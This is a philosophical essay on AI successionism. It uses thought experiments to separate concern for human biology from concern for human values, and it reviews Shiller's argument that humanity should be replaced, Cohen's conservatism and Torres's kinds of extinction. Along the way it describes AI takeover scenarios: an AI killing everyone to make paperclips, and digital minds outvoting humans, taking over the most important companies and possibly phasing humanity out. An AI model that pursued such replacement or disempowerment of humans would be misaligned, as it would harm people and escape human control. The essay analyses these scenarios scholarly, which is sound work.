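# Thought experiments on whether human biology or human values matter in succession by AI

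## What is being separated, and how can an imagined case separate it?

Succession by AI is the prospect that artificial intelligences take over humanity's place in shaping the future. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for them to replace humanity. Most people recoil from the idea, and they could have several reasons. Some are attached to human beings as a biological species. Others care about the things humans value, such as friendship, knowledge and beauty, and expect machines to drop them. Others are picturing humans being killed. Philosophers and AI researchers try to tell these attitudes apart with thought experiments. In these imagined cases, the reader takes certain facts, called stipulations, as given, however unlikely they are, and then judges the outcome.

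A much-repeated quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, shows how easily the attitudes are confused. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that at Musk's 44th birthday party, in Napa Valley in July 2015, Page told him that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", a person who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. (The usual spelling is "speciesist"; speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species.) Musk retold the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports him saying that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

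Page's word fits, at best, one of the replies that the various accounts give to Musk. The prediction that machines will destroy humanity is a complaint about killing. Walter Isaacson's biography, which puts the quarrel two years earlier, has Musk call human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, according to the Mammoth Times. That is a worry about consciousness, and conscious machines might go a long way towards meeting it. Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a blunter answer, in which Musk says that he is pro-human and likes humanity. Only there does he come near to favouring a species, and even there he may mean something else by it. Musk's own position may have moved since. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that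 starts up a computer's main system), and many readers took him to be accepting replacement, as the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, brought people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and several think tanks to a New York symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that humans would want it to replace them. Sigal Samuel describes the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Hendrycks (2026), who opposes such a replacement, warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge outcomes by total well-being, might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs.

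### Biology and values

Biological continuity holds if members of the human species, descended from earlier members, populate the future. Value continuity holds if those who shape the future care about what humans care about, or what humans would care about after reflection.

Value continuity is defined by what the successors care about. It is easily confused with a different condition, that the future should contain what we value. Either condition can hold without the other. Imagine a lone AI that cares as much as any person does about friendship, children and music, but has nobody to befriend, bring up or play for. It holds our values, but almost nothing we value exists. Now imagine AIs whose only aim is to collect recordings of human laughter, and who keep a large and cheerful human population to supply them. That future contains happiness, jokes and friends, but the AIs in charge care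 about none of these, and all three would disappear if the AIs found an easier source of recordings.

Successionists rely on the gap. According to Samuel's account for Vox, they think it is wrong even to align AI with human values, as most AI companies try to do. Yet Faggella told the symposium that AI might generate experiences of bliss and forms of moral value that people could never dream of. He expects a valuable future from successors that do not share our values.

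It is also unclear how close an AI's values must be to ours to count as shared. *Should The Future Be Human?* includes an optimistic story about AIs whose hopes differ from ours but are recognisable as hopes, and whose art would baffle us as *Ulysses* would baffle a caveman, but is still art. These AIs share our love of beauty, but probably not our love of music with a tune. A writer can make the same AIs seem less alien and more like us by describing their concerns more abstractly, so a well-made case has to state in some detail what they care about.

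Crossing the two kinds of continuity gives four futures. "Alien" here means foreign to human concerns, and has nothing to do with other planets.

| | Our values | Alien values |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | People live on and care about much the same things as now | People live on but care about things that would leave us cold |
| **AIs** | AIs take over and care about what people cared about | AIs take over and pursue ends foreign to us |

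In the human row, people both populate the future and shape it, but they could do one without the other. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the direction of the species. Living humans would still populate that future, so a handover is not a replacement and belongs in neither row. The grid also leaves out whether the successors descend from us, a question that divides people who favour replacement. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, contrasts those who want AIs built from scratch with those who want transformed versions of present people.

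### Changing one feature at a time

We can test whether a feature matters by changing it and holding everything else fixed, which John Stuart Mill called the method of difference. A test of biology compares a future of humans who hold our values with a future of AIs who hold our values. If we judge the future with AIs to be worse, biology must have made the difference, because nothing else changed. A test of values compares humans who hold our values with humans who hold alien ones.

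Moral philosophers often argue this way. James Rachels gave a well-known example, which Brown (2020) retells in *The Significance of Value Additivity*. One man sets out to drown his cousin and does. Another man sets out to drown his cousin, finds him already drowning, and does nothing to save him. The cases differ only in that the first man kills and the second lets die, and neither seems worse. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not in itself matter morally in cases of euthanasia either.

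The step from the cousins to euthanasia is the weak step in the argument, because it assumes that a feature which adds nothing in one setting adds nothing in any other, or more generally that each feature contributes a fixed amount whatever accompanies it. Kagan (1988) named this mistake in *The additive fallacy*. A numerical example is the easiest way to show what it would mean for succession. Two invented respondents, Anna and Ben, each score the four futures from 0 to 100 for how good they would be.

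| Future | Anna (invented) | Ben (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, our values | 90 | 90 |
| AIs, our values | 60 | 20 |
| Humans, alien values | 40 | 20 |
| AIs, alien values | 10 | 10 |

Anna's score drops by 30 points when AIs replace humans, whether the values are ours (90 − 60) or alien (40 − 10). It drops by 50 when alien values replace ours, whether among humans (90 − 40) or AIs (60 − 10). Her scores start at 10, with 30 added for humans and 50 for our values. Values therefore matter more to her than biology, and one comparison for each feature would have been enough to show this.

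By contrast, replacing humans with AIs lowers Ben's score by 70 points if the values are ours (90 − 20), but by only 10 if they are alien (20 − 10). Likewise, replacing our values with alien ones lowers his score by 70 points among humans and 10 among AIs. He starts at 10, adds 10 for humans, adds 10 for our values, and adds a further 60 for the combination of the two.

Suppose a researcher asks Ben to score two futures with our values, one with humans and one with AIs. The score falls by 70 points from the first to the second, and the researcher reports that biology drives his intuition. A colleague compares humans with our values to humans with alien values, sees the same fall, and reports that values drive it. Both measured correctly, but their effects add up to 140 points, while Ben's best and worst futures are only 80 points apart. A third researcher who started from AIs with alien values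 and changed one feature at a time would find a difference of 10 points for each, and might conclude that Ben hardly cares about either. Averaging doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it gives 40 points each for biology and values, and none of Ben's comparisons shows a difference of 40.

The contrast between Anna and Ben depends on treating their scores as amounts, not just as a ranking. If Ben could only rank the futures, he would put humans with our values at the top, AIs with alien values at the bottom, and the two mixed futures tied in between. The scores 90, 50, 50 and 10 fit that ranking just as well as his own, and they follow a rule like Anna's that adds 40 points for each feature. So researchers who collect only preferences between pairs of futures often can't tell whether biology and values work separately or together.

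Patterns like Ben's also appear in established ethical views. Brown takes an example from Graham Oddie, who draws on Kant: it is better that a virtuous person be happy than unhappy, and better that a vicious person be unhappy than happy. Whether happiness makes things better or worse therefore depends on the person's character. Brown also shows why we should not require the value of two facts together to always equal the sum of their separate values. If it did, a fact combined with itself would be worth twice what it is worth, which is possible only if every fact is worth nothing. A corrected rule, which avoids counting any part twice, is compatible with Kant's view and would also be compatible with Ben's scores.

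Brown concludes that only things that can exist by themselves have values that make a practical difference. Nothing can be red without being some particular shade of red, so no one ever has to choose plain redness. Being inhabited by humans seems similar, because in any future with people in charge, those people care about something, whether their values are like ours or alien. If that is right, Ben's four scores already contain everything he needs to choose between futures, and he loses nothing by not splitting them into a share for biology and a share for values.

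### What else changes with the successor

The method of difference fails if something else, called a confound, changes along with the feature under test. The pessimistic story in *Should The Future Be Human?* has many confounds. In it, an AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, with no consciousness, no art and no curiosity beyond what paperclips require. Nearly everybody will hate that future, but their reaction is almost no evidence about whether biology matters.

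Five confounds are common. Many stories of AI takeover include a massacre, and a reader can condemn the massacre without caring who lives afterwards. Even a bloodless succession may go ahead without the consent of the people it replaces, and a reader may give it a low score for that reason. A reader who suspects that machines feel nothing will picture a world of AIs as one without conscious experience. The successors may lead much happier or more miserable lives than people do, and the reader may be scoring their welfare. Finally, a reader told that the AIs share our values may doubt it and mark the future down for a risk that the case was supposed to exclude.

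Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* removes several of these confounds in turn. It supposes that the AIs are conscious, exist as distinct individuals and care about art and philosophy, and finds that some resistance to replacement remains. It traces that resistance to the basic rights of life, liberty and property rather than to loyalty to the species, and Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace us by force. The case therefore still involves killing and consent after the other confounds are removed. The essay adds that AIs of this acceptable kind will not appear by default. This is a doubt about the outcome, and it would remain however much goodwill one had towards machines.

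### What "human extinction" can mean

Killing and consent concern how humanity might end, while the table of four futures concerns what comes afterwards. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls the process Going Extinct and the state that follows Being Extinct. Torres illustrates the difference with two people who agree that extinction by pandemic would be bad. One is thinking only of the suffering and the about 8 billion lives cut short. The other is also thinking of everyone who would never be born, which Carl Sagan estimated at 500 trillion people if humanity lasted another ten million years.

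Cases without violence make the disagreement easier to see. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone that having children is wrong, so the species dies out over 120 years. On what Torres calls equivalence views, the badness of extinction is just the badness of the process of Going Extinct, so if the AI used good arguments and coerced nobody, nothing bad has happened. On further-loss views, the empty future is a further loss, even if extinction comes about peacefully. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. On pro-extinctionist views, the state of Being Extinct would be an improvement, though most people who hold these views condemn bringing it about violently.

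Torres leans towards an equivalence view, with qualifications, and is also among the fiercest critics of Silicon Valley's plans to replace humanity. These positions are consistent. Someone can strongly oppose successionism because of what it would do to the living and still place no value on biological continuity in itself, so opposition alone doesn't show that a person values it.

If someone does see a further loss, whether AI successors could make up for it depends on what that person thinks is lost. If it is happiness, happy AIs could supply it. Torres also quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler on singing, dancing, friendship and family celebrations. Scheffler argues that many of the things we value are forms of human activity or depend on them. If someone values people singing, an AI can share that value completely and still be unable to satisfy it without people. This may be one reason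 for scores like Ben's.

The word "humanity" can mean only the species *Homo sapiens*, or it can include successors too. Torres cites Nick Bostrom, who uses it for all Earth-originating intelligent life, and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. So two people can both say they oppose human extinction even though one wants to preserve the species and the other doesn't care whether it survives, or even argues for replacing it, as the philosopher Derek Shiller does.

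The narrow sense matches biological continuity, but the broad senses do not match value continuity. On Bostrom's definition, humanity survives in all four futures, including the one where AIs have taken over and pursue ends foreign to us. Greaves and MacAskill's definition excludes machines that lack moral status, but a being can have moral status without caring about anything people care about.

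In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns defines humanity as requiring both human bodies and reason, culture and flourishing. She imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason, leaving the species alive without language, art or science, and concludes that humanity would be over. She also holds that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Reason, culture and flourishing are capacities and a condition of life, which are not quite the same as values, but her view is close to Ben's in structure because both place nearly all the worth in the combination.

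### Causes and justifications

Suppose that careful cases, free of confounds, showed that Anna takes off 30 points when AIs replace humans. That would establish that the replacement affects her judgment, but not whether it should. Explanations of the opposing view have the same limit. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes the spread of successionist ideas to the discomfort of people who build AI and know its dangers, which gives them a motive to favour any story in which they are heroes, on the right side of history, with a good future ahead. This explanation may well be correct, but it does not make successionism false, just as an evolutionary account of loyalty to one's own kind would not make that loyalty a mistake. People's answers also change with the wording of a case, which is another reason not to treat a score as an argument.

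Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, is quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* as saying that there is nothing sacred about human DNA. This is a claim about justification, so a survey in which most people felt otherwise would not refute it. Finneron-Burns accepts that anyone who thinks human bodies matter must explain why, and she offers an explanation from the philosopher Bernard Williams. On this account, it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots reason and make art, but it can still matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

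That would be a partial reason, one that depends on a person's own relation to someone, and it is relevant to Page's insult. Parents who save their own child first don't have to believe that other children count for less. Similarly, a man who says he likes humanity may favour his own side without claiming that digital minds have less moral weight, in which case he is not a speciesist in the sense defined above. But only humans can have this reason, so an impartial observer or an AI would need a different one to favour humanity.

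## Would anything be lost if AIs that share our values replaced every human?

Suppose the intelligent beings of the future care about friendship, knowledge and music as much as we do, but none of them is human. Human values continue in this case without human biology, so any loss would have to lie in something other than the successors' values. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that nothing of great weight would be lost, and that we should gently bring our species to an end to make room for something better.

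### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to build artificial minds that match natural minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the capacities for happiness and friendship. Shiller also assumes that engineers will find it fairly easy to leave out our faults. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, so we grow old, want things we cannot have and treat each other cruelly. Artificial creatures could be wise, caring, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

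He also needs a reason to choose the future with the better lives, and his Future Beneficence Principle provides one. If we can make future generations much better off with a comparatively small sacrifice, we should, even if our choice changes who those future people are. The last clause addresses the non-identity problem. Almost any large policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people are born. If a government squanders its country's resources, the people living there two centuries later will be poor, but they would never have existed under a thriftier policy, so it is hard to say that the government made them worse off.

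Most people think that squandering the resources is wrong anyway. Shiller calls this conviction the Future Nonmaleficence Principle and argues that anyone who accepts it should accept beneficence too. The usual distinction between making people worse off and failing to make them better off doesn't apply when a choice decides who will exist, because no particular person ends up worse off. The only remaining objection is that someone chose a future with less well-being over one with more, and a generation that declines to create a much better future makes the same choice. Shiller also argues that the future depends too heavily on our decisions for history to have a default course that we must not fall below but need not rise above. He adds that nearly every policy with distant effects does both good and harm, so if only the harm counted, we would have to give up most such policies.

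Shiller argues that human lives fall well short of the best possible lives, and that the land, energy and effort that sustain them could sustain artificial creatures who live much better. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Shiller sees no reason to restrict the selection to biological children. He concludes with the Artificial Replacement Thesis: once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them. His argument isn't specific to humans, since he finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all other animal life on Earth for the same purpose.

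Under this plan, nobody dies early. People might have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation might be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller claims only that the change would be the good and decent thing to do. He does not defend imposing it on people who reject it, and he leaves open whether we have a duty to make it. His case therefore avoids two of the usual confounds, killing and lack of consent.

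Shiller considers three objections. The first is that hardship may give human lives a depth that perfect lives would lack. He agrees that obstacles can improve a life, but he doubts that evolution happened to produce the ideal amount of misery, and he notes that we don't teach our children to mismanage money so that their later solvency will mean more. If some failings do improve a life, designers can include them, even gambling problems and neurotic failures in love. The second objection is that we could perfect humans instead. He expects this to be harder than designing new beings, because nobody designed our bodies for easy repair, and even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the diversity of the world. He replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off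 beings just for variety.

### Better lives as a confound

Shiller's successors have good characters, but they also have much better lives than ours, so his case changes welfare along with biology. People who accept his conclusion may therefore still value human biology. Suppose that Anna, the invented respondent who scores humans with our values at 90 and AIs with our values at 60, adds 35 points for much happier lives. She then gives Shiller's future 95 points and votes for replacement, even though she still takes off 30 points for the missing humans.

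A fair test would make the AIs no happier, no kinder and no easier to sustain than the humans they replace. Shiller's argument from the Future Beneficence Principle would then give no reason to replace anybody. He could still say that nothing would be lost, since he compares attachment to one's species with bias in favour of one's sex or race.

The principle also has an exception for cases where we would have to sacrifice a lot. If people would spend their lives grieving over the end of humanity, that grief is part of the sacrifice. Shiller expects the last generations to live in relative comfort, but their comfort would depend partly on how much they care about the survival of the species, which the thought experiment was meant to test.

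Shiller notes that a sceptic could reject his argument by denying that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever recognise them, but this doesn't answer the moral question. A sceptic could also claim that we owe future generations very little, though few people hold this view, or that human beings have something nothing else can replace. Shiller considers whether naturalness could be that irreplaceable thing and dismisses the idea as ad hoc, but other people have proposed better candidates.

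### The asteroid and the takeover

People who want to delay advanced AI often argue that human extinction would destroy an enormous future, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long wait. A utilitarian critic of this argument compares two disasters. In one, an asteroid kills everybody and no civilisation ever arises again. In the other, AIs take over and humans die out, but the AIs build a civilisation that spreads among the stars. The critic agrees that the takeover is a catastrophe for the people it kills, but argues that only the asteroid destroys the enormous future. On this view, someone who thinks the takeover destroys as much future value as the asteroid must be giving special weight to the human species as a category.

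Other people object that their concern was always values. They argue that AIs would probably care about different things than we do, so a universe under AI control would be worse by our standards, and that it would be just as bad if our grandchildren stopped caring about everything we care about. The critic replies that this sounds parochial if "human values" is replaced with "North American values", and that we know too little about the values of future AIs to assume the worst. Another objector doubts that AIs would have any moral status, and thinks that limiting moral concern to sentient beings is as much a choice as limiting it to humans. This objector also says outright that the survival of human civilisation matters more than an AI civilisation that killed everyone.

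The critic's inference about why people fear a takeover fails, because the killing, alien values or a lack of consciousness could explain the fear just as well. The comparison works better if we specify what the critic left open, by supposing that the AIs are conscious and share our values, and that humanity fades out peacefully with everyone's agreement. Anyone who still thinks this is as bad as the asteroid places all the value of the future in the presence of humans. Someone who thinks it is bad, but much less bad than the asteroid, gives some weight to the human species and some to the rest of civilisation.

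The critic also compares two scenarios. In A, everyone now alive gets another hundred years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the world. In B, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a new population of humans takes over. The critic expects most people to choose A, and they probably would. But A also gives the person choosing a far better life, so the choice shows only that the survival of the species doesn't outweigh everything else. A test of whether it matters at all would give the living the same hundred years in both scenarios and change only who replaces them.

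### From family to species

One opponent of successionism concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that requires human flesh. This writer objects to replacement because they prefer their own kind, just as they prefer their own relatives. They would not kill or sterilise their family to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people.

This reason appeals to partiality, and the writer has already given up the impartial argument. A stranger might well prefer the kinder and happier family, and the writer objects only when successionists ask the writer's own family to prefer it too. The writer describes the preference for one's own as inborn, but so may be the urge to hurt one's rivals, which decent people resist.

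The family case also has a confound, because killing or sterilising your relatives is wrong whether or not anybody replaces them. If they instead lived long lives and freely chose not to have children, and the kinder, happier strangers moved into the house afterwards, most of the horror would disappear. Many people would still be sorry that the family had ended, and only this milder regret is relevant to a humanity that dwindles in the way Shiller describes.

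Such a reason may not extend to a whole species. Parents' special reasons to care for a child come largely from a shared history of care, promises and dependence. Nobody alive has such a history with the humans of the year 12,000, with whom we share only a species and a very long chain of ancestry. The critic from the asteroid example thinks that caring about the species in this way resembles the nationalism of someone who values a nation's survival above the welfare of its people. Bernard Williams's appeal to kinship with our own kind answers this objection only if kinship doesn't require a personal relationship.

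Families are a poor model for loyalty to biology. Suppose a mother learns that the hospital gave her the wrong baby ten years ago. She may want to find the child she gave birth to, but the child she has raised does not become a stranger to her. If family loyalty follows shared life and upbringing, it could extend to artificial minds that grew up among us. Whether loyalty to "my kind" excludes AIs also depends on what "my kind" means. When pressed on this, another opponent of successionism named friends, loved ones and people who love a certain kind of enlightenment morality. AIs that share our values would belong to the last group and could come to belong to the others.

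Partiality might also extend to the distant future through a chain of relationships. A woman cares about her daughter, the daughter will care about her own children, and so on, so the woman has some reason to care how her great-grandchildren fare. But this reason depends on whom each generation loves. If the daughter chooses to bring up an artificial child, the woman has as much reason to care about that child as she would about a biological grandchild.

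Loyalty to the species has an advantage over loyalty to a family because everyone now deciding about AI is human, whereas parents' loyalties conflict when a lifeboat has one seat left. If each of the people deciding has a reason to favour humans, they can agree on a policy without first agreeing on a theory of value. Some of them add that the policy would wrong nobody, since we do no harm to possible AIs by never creating them. The same is true of possible humans, though, so this removes an objection to continuing the species but doesn't give a reason to continue it. It also applies only before the AIs exist. Humans who favoured their own kind would still owe conscious AIs some restraint, just as a parent may feed her own child first but may not take the neighbour's food to do it.

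### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a reason that does not have to be partial. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. We may value a thing as the particular thing it is, beyond the value it contains, or because of its special relation to us. Cohen adds, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes. A review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as non-absolute, so a large enough gain could justify the replacement.

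Valuing something for its relation to us is still partiality, but anyone can value it as the particular thing it is. An AI could agree that a medieval cathedral should stay standing even though a finer building would fit on the site. It could likewise think that humanity should continue even if something better could take its place.

It is less clear which existing thing a peaceful replacement would destroy. Living people would live out their lives. Future humans do not exist yet, so a bias towards existing things gives them no advantage over future AIs. That leaves humanity as a whole, a single thing with a long history. People who value humanity in this way can accept that individuals die and others take their place, and still think that something irreplaceable would end with the last human. Shiller's main argument is based on the total well-being in individual lives, which would not include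 this loss.

Conservatism of Cohen's kind also implies that the order of events matters. If the first intelligent beings on Earth had been artificial creatures with our values, and humans had never existed, a conservative would have no reason to regret that or to wish that humans had existed instead. The conservative objects to replacing humans who already exist, so a person who gives a low score to a future of AIs may be judging the change and not the future itself.

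Philosophers disagree about why the bias would be justified and how far it extends. Nebel, in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, separates three versions of it and finds problems with two. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces it to the attachments we form to things that are part of our lives, which are painful to break. If he is right, the reason to keep humanity going is strong for people attached to it, but it might fade over a long decline if later generations became attached to their artificial companions instead.

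Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge acts by their results can also explain many of Cohen's examples, by treating a thing's historical significance as part of its value. Humans began the traditions of art and science that the AIs would inherit, and no later being could have done that, however talented. On this explanation, an impartial observer should count the end of humanity as a loss, though a sufficiently better future might outweigh it. Sass also suggests that we may have stronger reasons to preserve historically significant things than to create new value.

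An essay against successionism makes a similar point with a forest. A salesman offers to replace the forest with plastic plants and drones that are greener and livelier than the originals. Whenever a visitor names something they love about the real forest, such as its smell or its insects, the salesman promises to build more of it. The visitor is right to be suspicious, because nobody can list everything that makes a forest good, and the replacement will probably lack something nobody listed.

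But this is a worry about bad copies. One reader of the essay proposed a much better replacement, with living trees the size of redwoods, peaches and walnuts to pick, streams, glowing mushrooms, no ticks, and bears that never attack people. The reader would gladly exchange many ordinary forests for this one, though not all of them, since variety has value too. Replacing humans with AIs that share our values is closer to the reader's forest than to the plastic one, because we are assuming that nothing is missing from the successors' values. A person who still refuses the exchange either doubts that assumption or agrees with Cohen that existing things have a claim to stay, and the plastic forest example doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

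### If humans are doomed anyway

In all these cases the AIs take a place that humans could have kept. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) instead imagine a slow disaster, such as irreversible climate change or a run of incurable viruses, that will make the Earth uninhabitable for us. They hold that humans collectively have intrinsic value, perhaps the greatest in the universe if we are alone in it, and want to save at least part of that value by building humanoid robots to succeed us. Their model is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who studies a sick girl so that she can replace her if the girl dies. They propose that an algorithm choose which human traits to pass on, because people would never agree.

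The choice is now between AIs and nobody. Neither future contains humans, so preferring the AIs doesn't show how much biology matters, only that the person sees some worth in a world without humans. Suppose Anna and Ben both score an empty planet at 0, but Anna gives AIs with our values 60 points and Ben gives them 20. Both would build the AIs, despite their very different views about replacing a healthy humanity. The choice only separates them from people who think the AIs are no better than an empty planet.

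Lavazza and Vilaça complicate the test by allowing that the robots may feel nothing. They think unconscious successors could still behave morally and could try to restart life from chemicals, or speed up evolution until conscious beings appeared again. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), their reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, they suggest that even if only sentient beings have intrinsic value, such robots would be worth having as a means to it. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that an unconscious world would contain much of value in itself. He thinks few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote brilliant books, if nobody would ever consciously read them. He finds the case for conscious successors much stronger. They are also the right ones to imagine when testing whether biology matters.

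Erler also objects that the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. If a hostile superintelligence caused our extinction, it might block the successors as well, and a friendly network of AIs strong enough to stop it could presumably save the humans too. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, answer that we can do both. They see the robots as an insurance policy and do not want to hasten our extinction on the ground that humans are imperfect. The comparison is apt because people who insure their houses against fire value the payout but would much rather keep the house.

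### A token human population

One of Shiller's replies about diversity suggests another variant. He allows that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities, and he thinks that if preserving a species has value in itself, the number of members we keep probably makes no difference. Suppose that 10,000 people live on in comfortable settlements among trillions of AIs who share their values. The species survives, but humans are only a tiny part of the future. The case separates humanity's existence from its size and importance.

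If the settlements remove someone's objection entirely, that person cared about the species as a kind, roughly as a conservationist cares about giant pandas. I expect many people to be only partly satisfied, and further changes to the case could show why. If raising the population to a billion helps, the number of human lives matters to them. If giving the 10,000 their own government helps, they were worried about power. Some may suspect that the settlers would live like animals in a zoo, and a fuller description of their daily lives might resolve that concern.

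The reasons from family and from existing value both fit this variant badly. Most people alive today might have no descendants in the settlements, so the wish for one's family line to continue would usually go unmet. Cohen's reason depends on what we are trying to conserve. 10,000 people may be enough to conserve the species, but they are too few to conserve human civilisation, with its cities and thousands of languages. AIs that share our values might keep the languages going, but then the AIs would be doing most of the conserving.

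### If humans survive but lose power

In the last variant, a large human population survives but loses control of the world. Digital minds, computer systems capable of well-being, want to own themselves, choose their work, receive wages and vote. People might create them as companions, as copies of someone they had lost, or by accident, and then grant them rights because refusing seemed unjust. Software is easy to copy, so digital minds could soon outnumber human voters, and some might grow rich enough to own the most important companies. Control changes hands without a war, and those who run the world share human values.

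This future has both biological continuity and value continuity, so anyone who objects to it must have something else in mind, most likely that humans no longer govern themselves. People often want to run their own affairs even when somebody with the same values would run them equally well. A colony, for example, might want independence from a governor it has no other complaint against. To test this explanation, suppose that humans keep political control of the Earth and digital minds govern everywhere else. If this satisfies the objectors, they wanted self-government; if it doesn't, they were making the much larger demand that humans steer the future of the universe.

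Digital minds might not support us forever, even if they share our values. They might need far fewer resources than we do to live equally well, and could come to see us as a wasteful use of land and energy. We might reason similarly about a small group of people who could live well only at a cost of a trillion dollars. Many societies would help them up to a point, and some might then look for a humane way to phase the group out. But if supporting humanity took only a ten-millionth of their resources, digital minds might keep us for the same reasons people look after their grandparents or respect a weaker country's borders.

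"AIs that share our values" is ambiguous, and what such AIs would do depends partly on which meaning is intended. Suppose a woman favours her own kind. An AI could share that value by favouring its own kind, which is AIs, or by favouring humans, as she does. The first AI could replace humanity without believing it had done wrong. The second would try to keep humanity going, and if a disaster it could not prevent wiped us out, it would count our absence as a loss.

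## Would human survival be worth much if the survivors had alien values?

The reverse of Shiller's thought experiment keeps humans but changes their values. In the year 3000, humans fill the Earth, but we would care little about most of what matters to them. If that future seems hardly better to us than an empty planet, then the survival of our species is only a small part of what we want.

### Strange, cruel and indifferent survivors

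"Alien values" could describe at least three kinds of survivors. They might be merely strange: healthy, gentle people who spend forty years at a time composing sequences of smells, find friendship dull, and never wonder how the universe works. They might be cruel, and torment captives for entertainment. Or they might be indifferent, and eat, sleep and have children when the urge takes them, but find nothing worth protecting or finishing.

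A reader may give all three a low score for different reasons. Nobody suffers in the strange survivors' world, so a low score there is good evidence that the reader wants our own values to continue, although describing the smells as a demanding art would win their composers some sympathy. A low score for the cruel survivors may come only from pity for their captives. We can remove this confound by replacing the captives with lifelike dolls, so that nobody gets hurt. Anyone who still recoils objects to cruelty itself. A low score for the indifferent survivors suggests that a good future needs somebody who cares about something, but that something might be as strange to us as composing smells.

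How low the score is also matters. Anna and Ben both think humans with alien values would be much worse than humans with our values, but still better than an empty planet. Many people would score the cruel survivors below zero and prefer that the species had ended. These judgments don't show how much biology contributes, because they don't compare the survivors with AIs that hold the same alien values.

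Philosophers have described other kinds of survival that seem hardly worth having. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population, and a world in which every human leads a wretched life. She concludes that humanity would be over in both cases. But neither case is much evidence about values, because the couple may love everything we love, and the people in the wretched world may long for what we would long for. She also discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch without knowing that an earlier one existed. Frick thinks that a lot of what we mean by "humanity" would be gone. Yet each generation could work out our values afresh, in which case it would lack an inheritance from earlier generations rather than our values.

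### Normative extinction

Torres (2023) distinguishes three kinds of extinction in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*. Terminal extinction means *Homo sapiens* disappears for good. Final extinction means it disappears and leaves no successors. Normative extinction means we have successors, but they lack something our successors ought to have. If an AI killed everyone and then made nothing but paperclips, our extinction would be terminal and normative but not final, because the AI would have succeeded us.

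Torres illustrates normative extinction with machines, but the definition also fits ordinary human descendants. Each generation succeeds the one before it, so it could happen while billions of humans were alive and well.

Everyone has to decide for themselves what successors ought to have. Torres mentions consciousness and a certain moral status, and a reader could add a love of knowledge or a horror of cruelty. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the year 3000 and still disagree about whether humanity will have gone extinct in this sense by then. A strict Calvinist from Geneva in 1560 might have to say that this has already happened there.

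Some thinkers worry more that humanity will change too little than too much. Torres quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who warns that preserving humanity for ever as it is now might squander our legacy. Bostrom says that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature may be an existential catastrophe. Torres takes such remarks as evidence that these writers do not ultimately care whether our species survives. The remarks are weaker evidence that they would accept successors with alien values, since a person can want a longer life and a sharper mind and still hope to keep the same values.

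Survivors with alien values, like AI successors, could make up for lost happiness if they were happy themselves. But some people, as Torres explains, regret that extinction would leave great projects unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. Survivors who never wondered how the universe works would do nothing to finish that theory. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that humans are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility for what they do, and that morality would lose its foothold in the physical world if we disappeared. On his view, even cruel survivors would preserve something important, because they could do wrong only if they could take responsibility for their actions.

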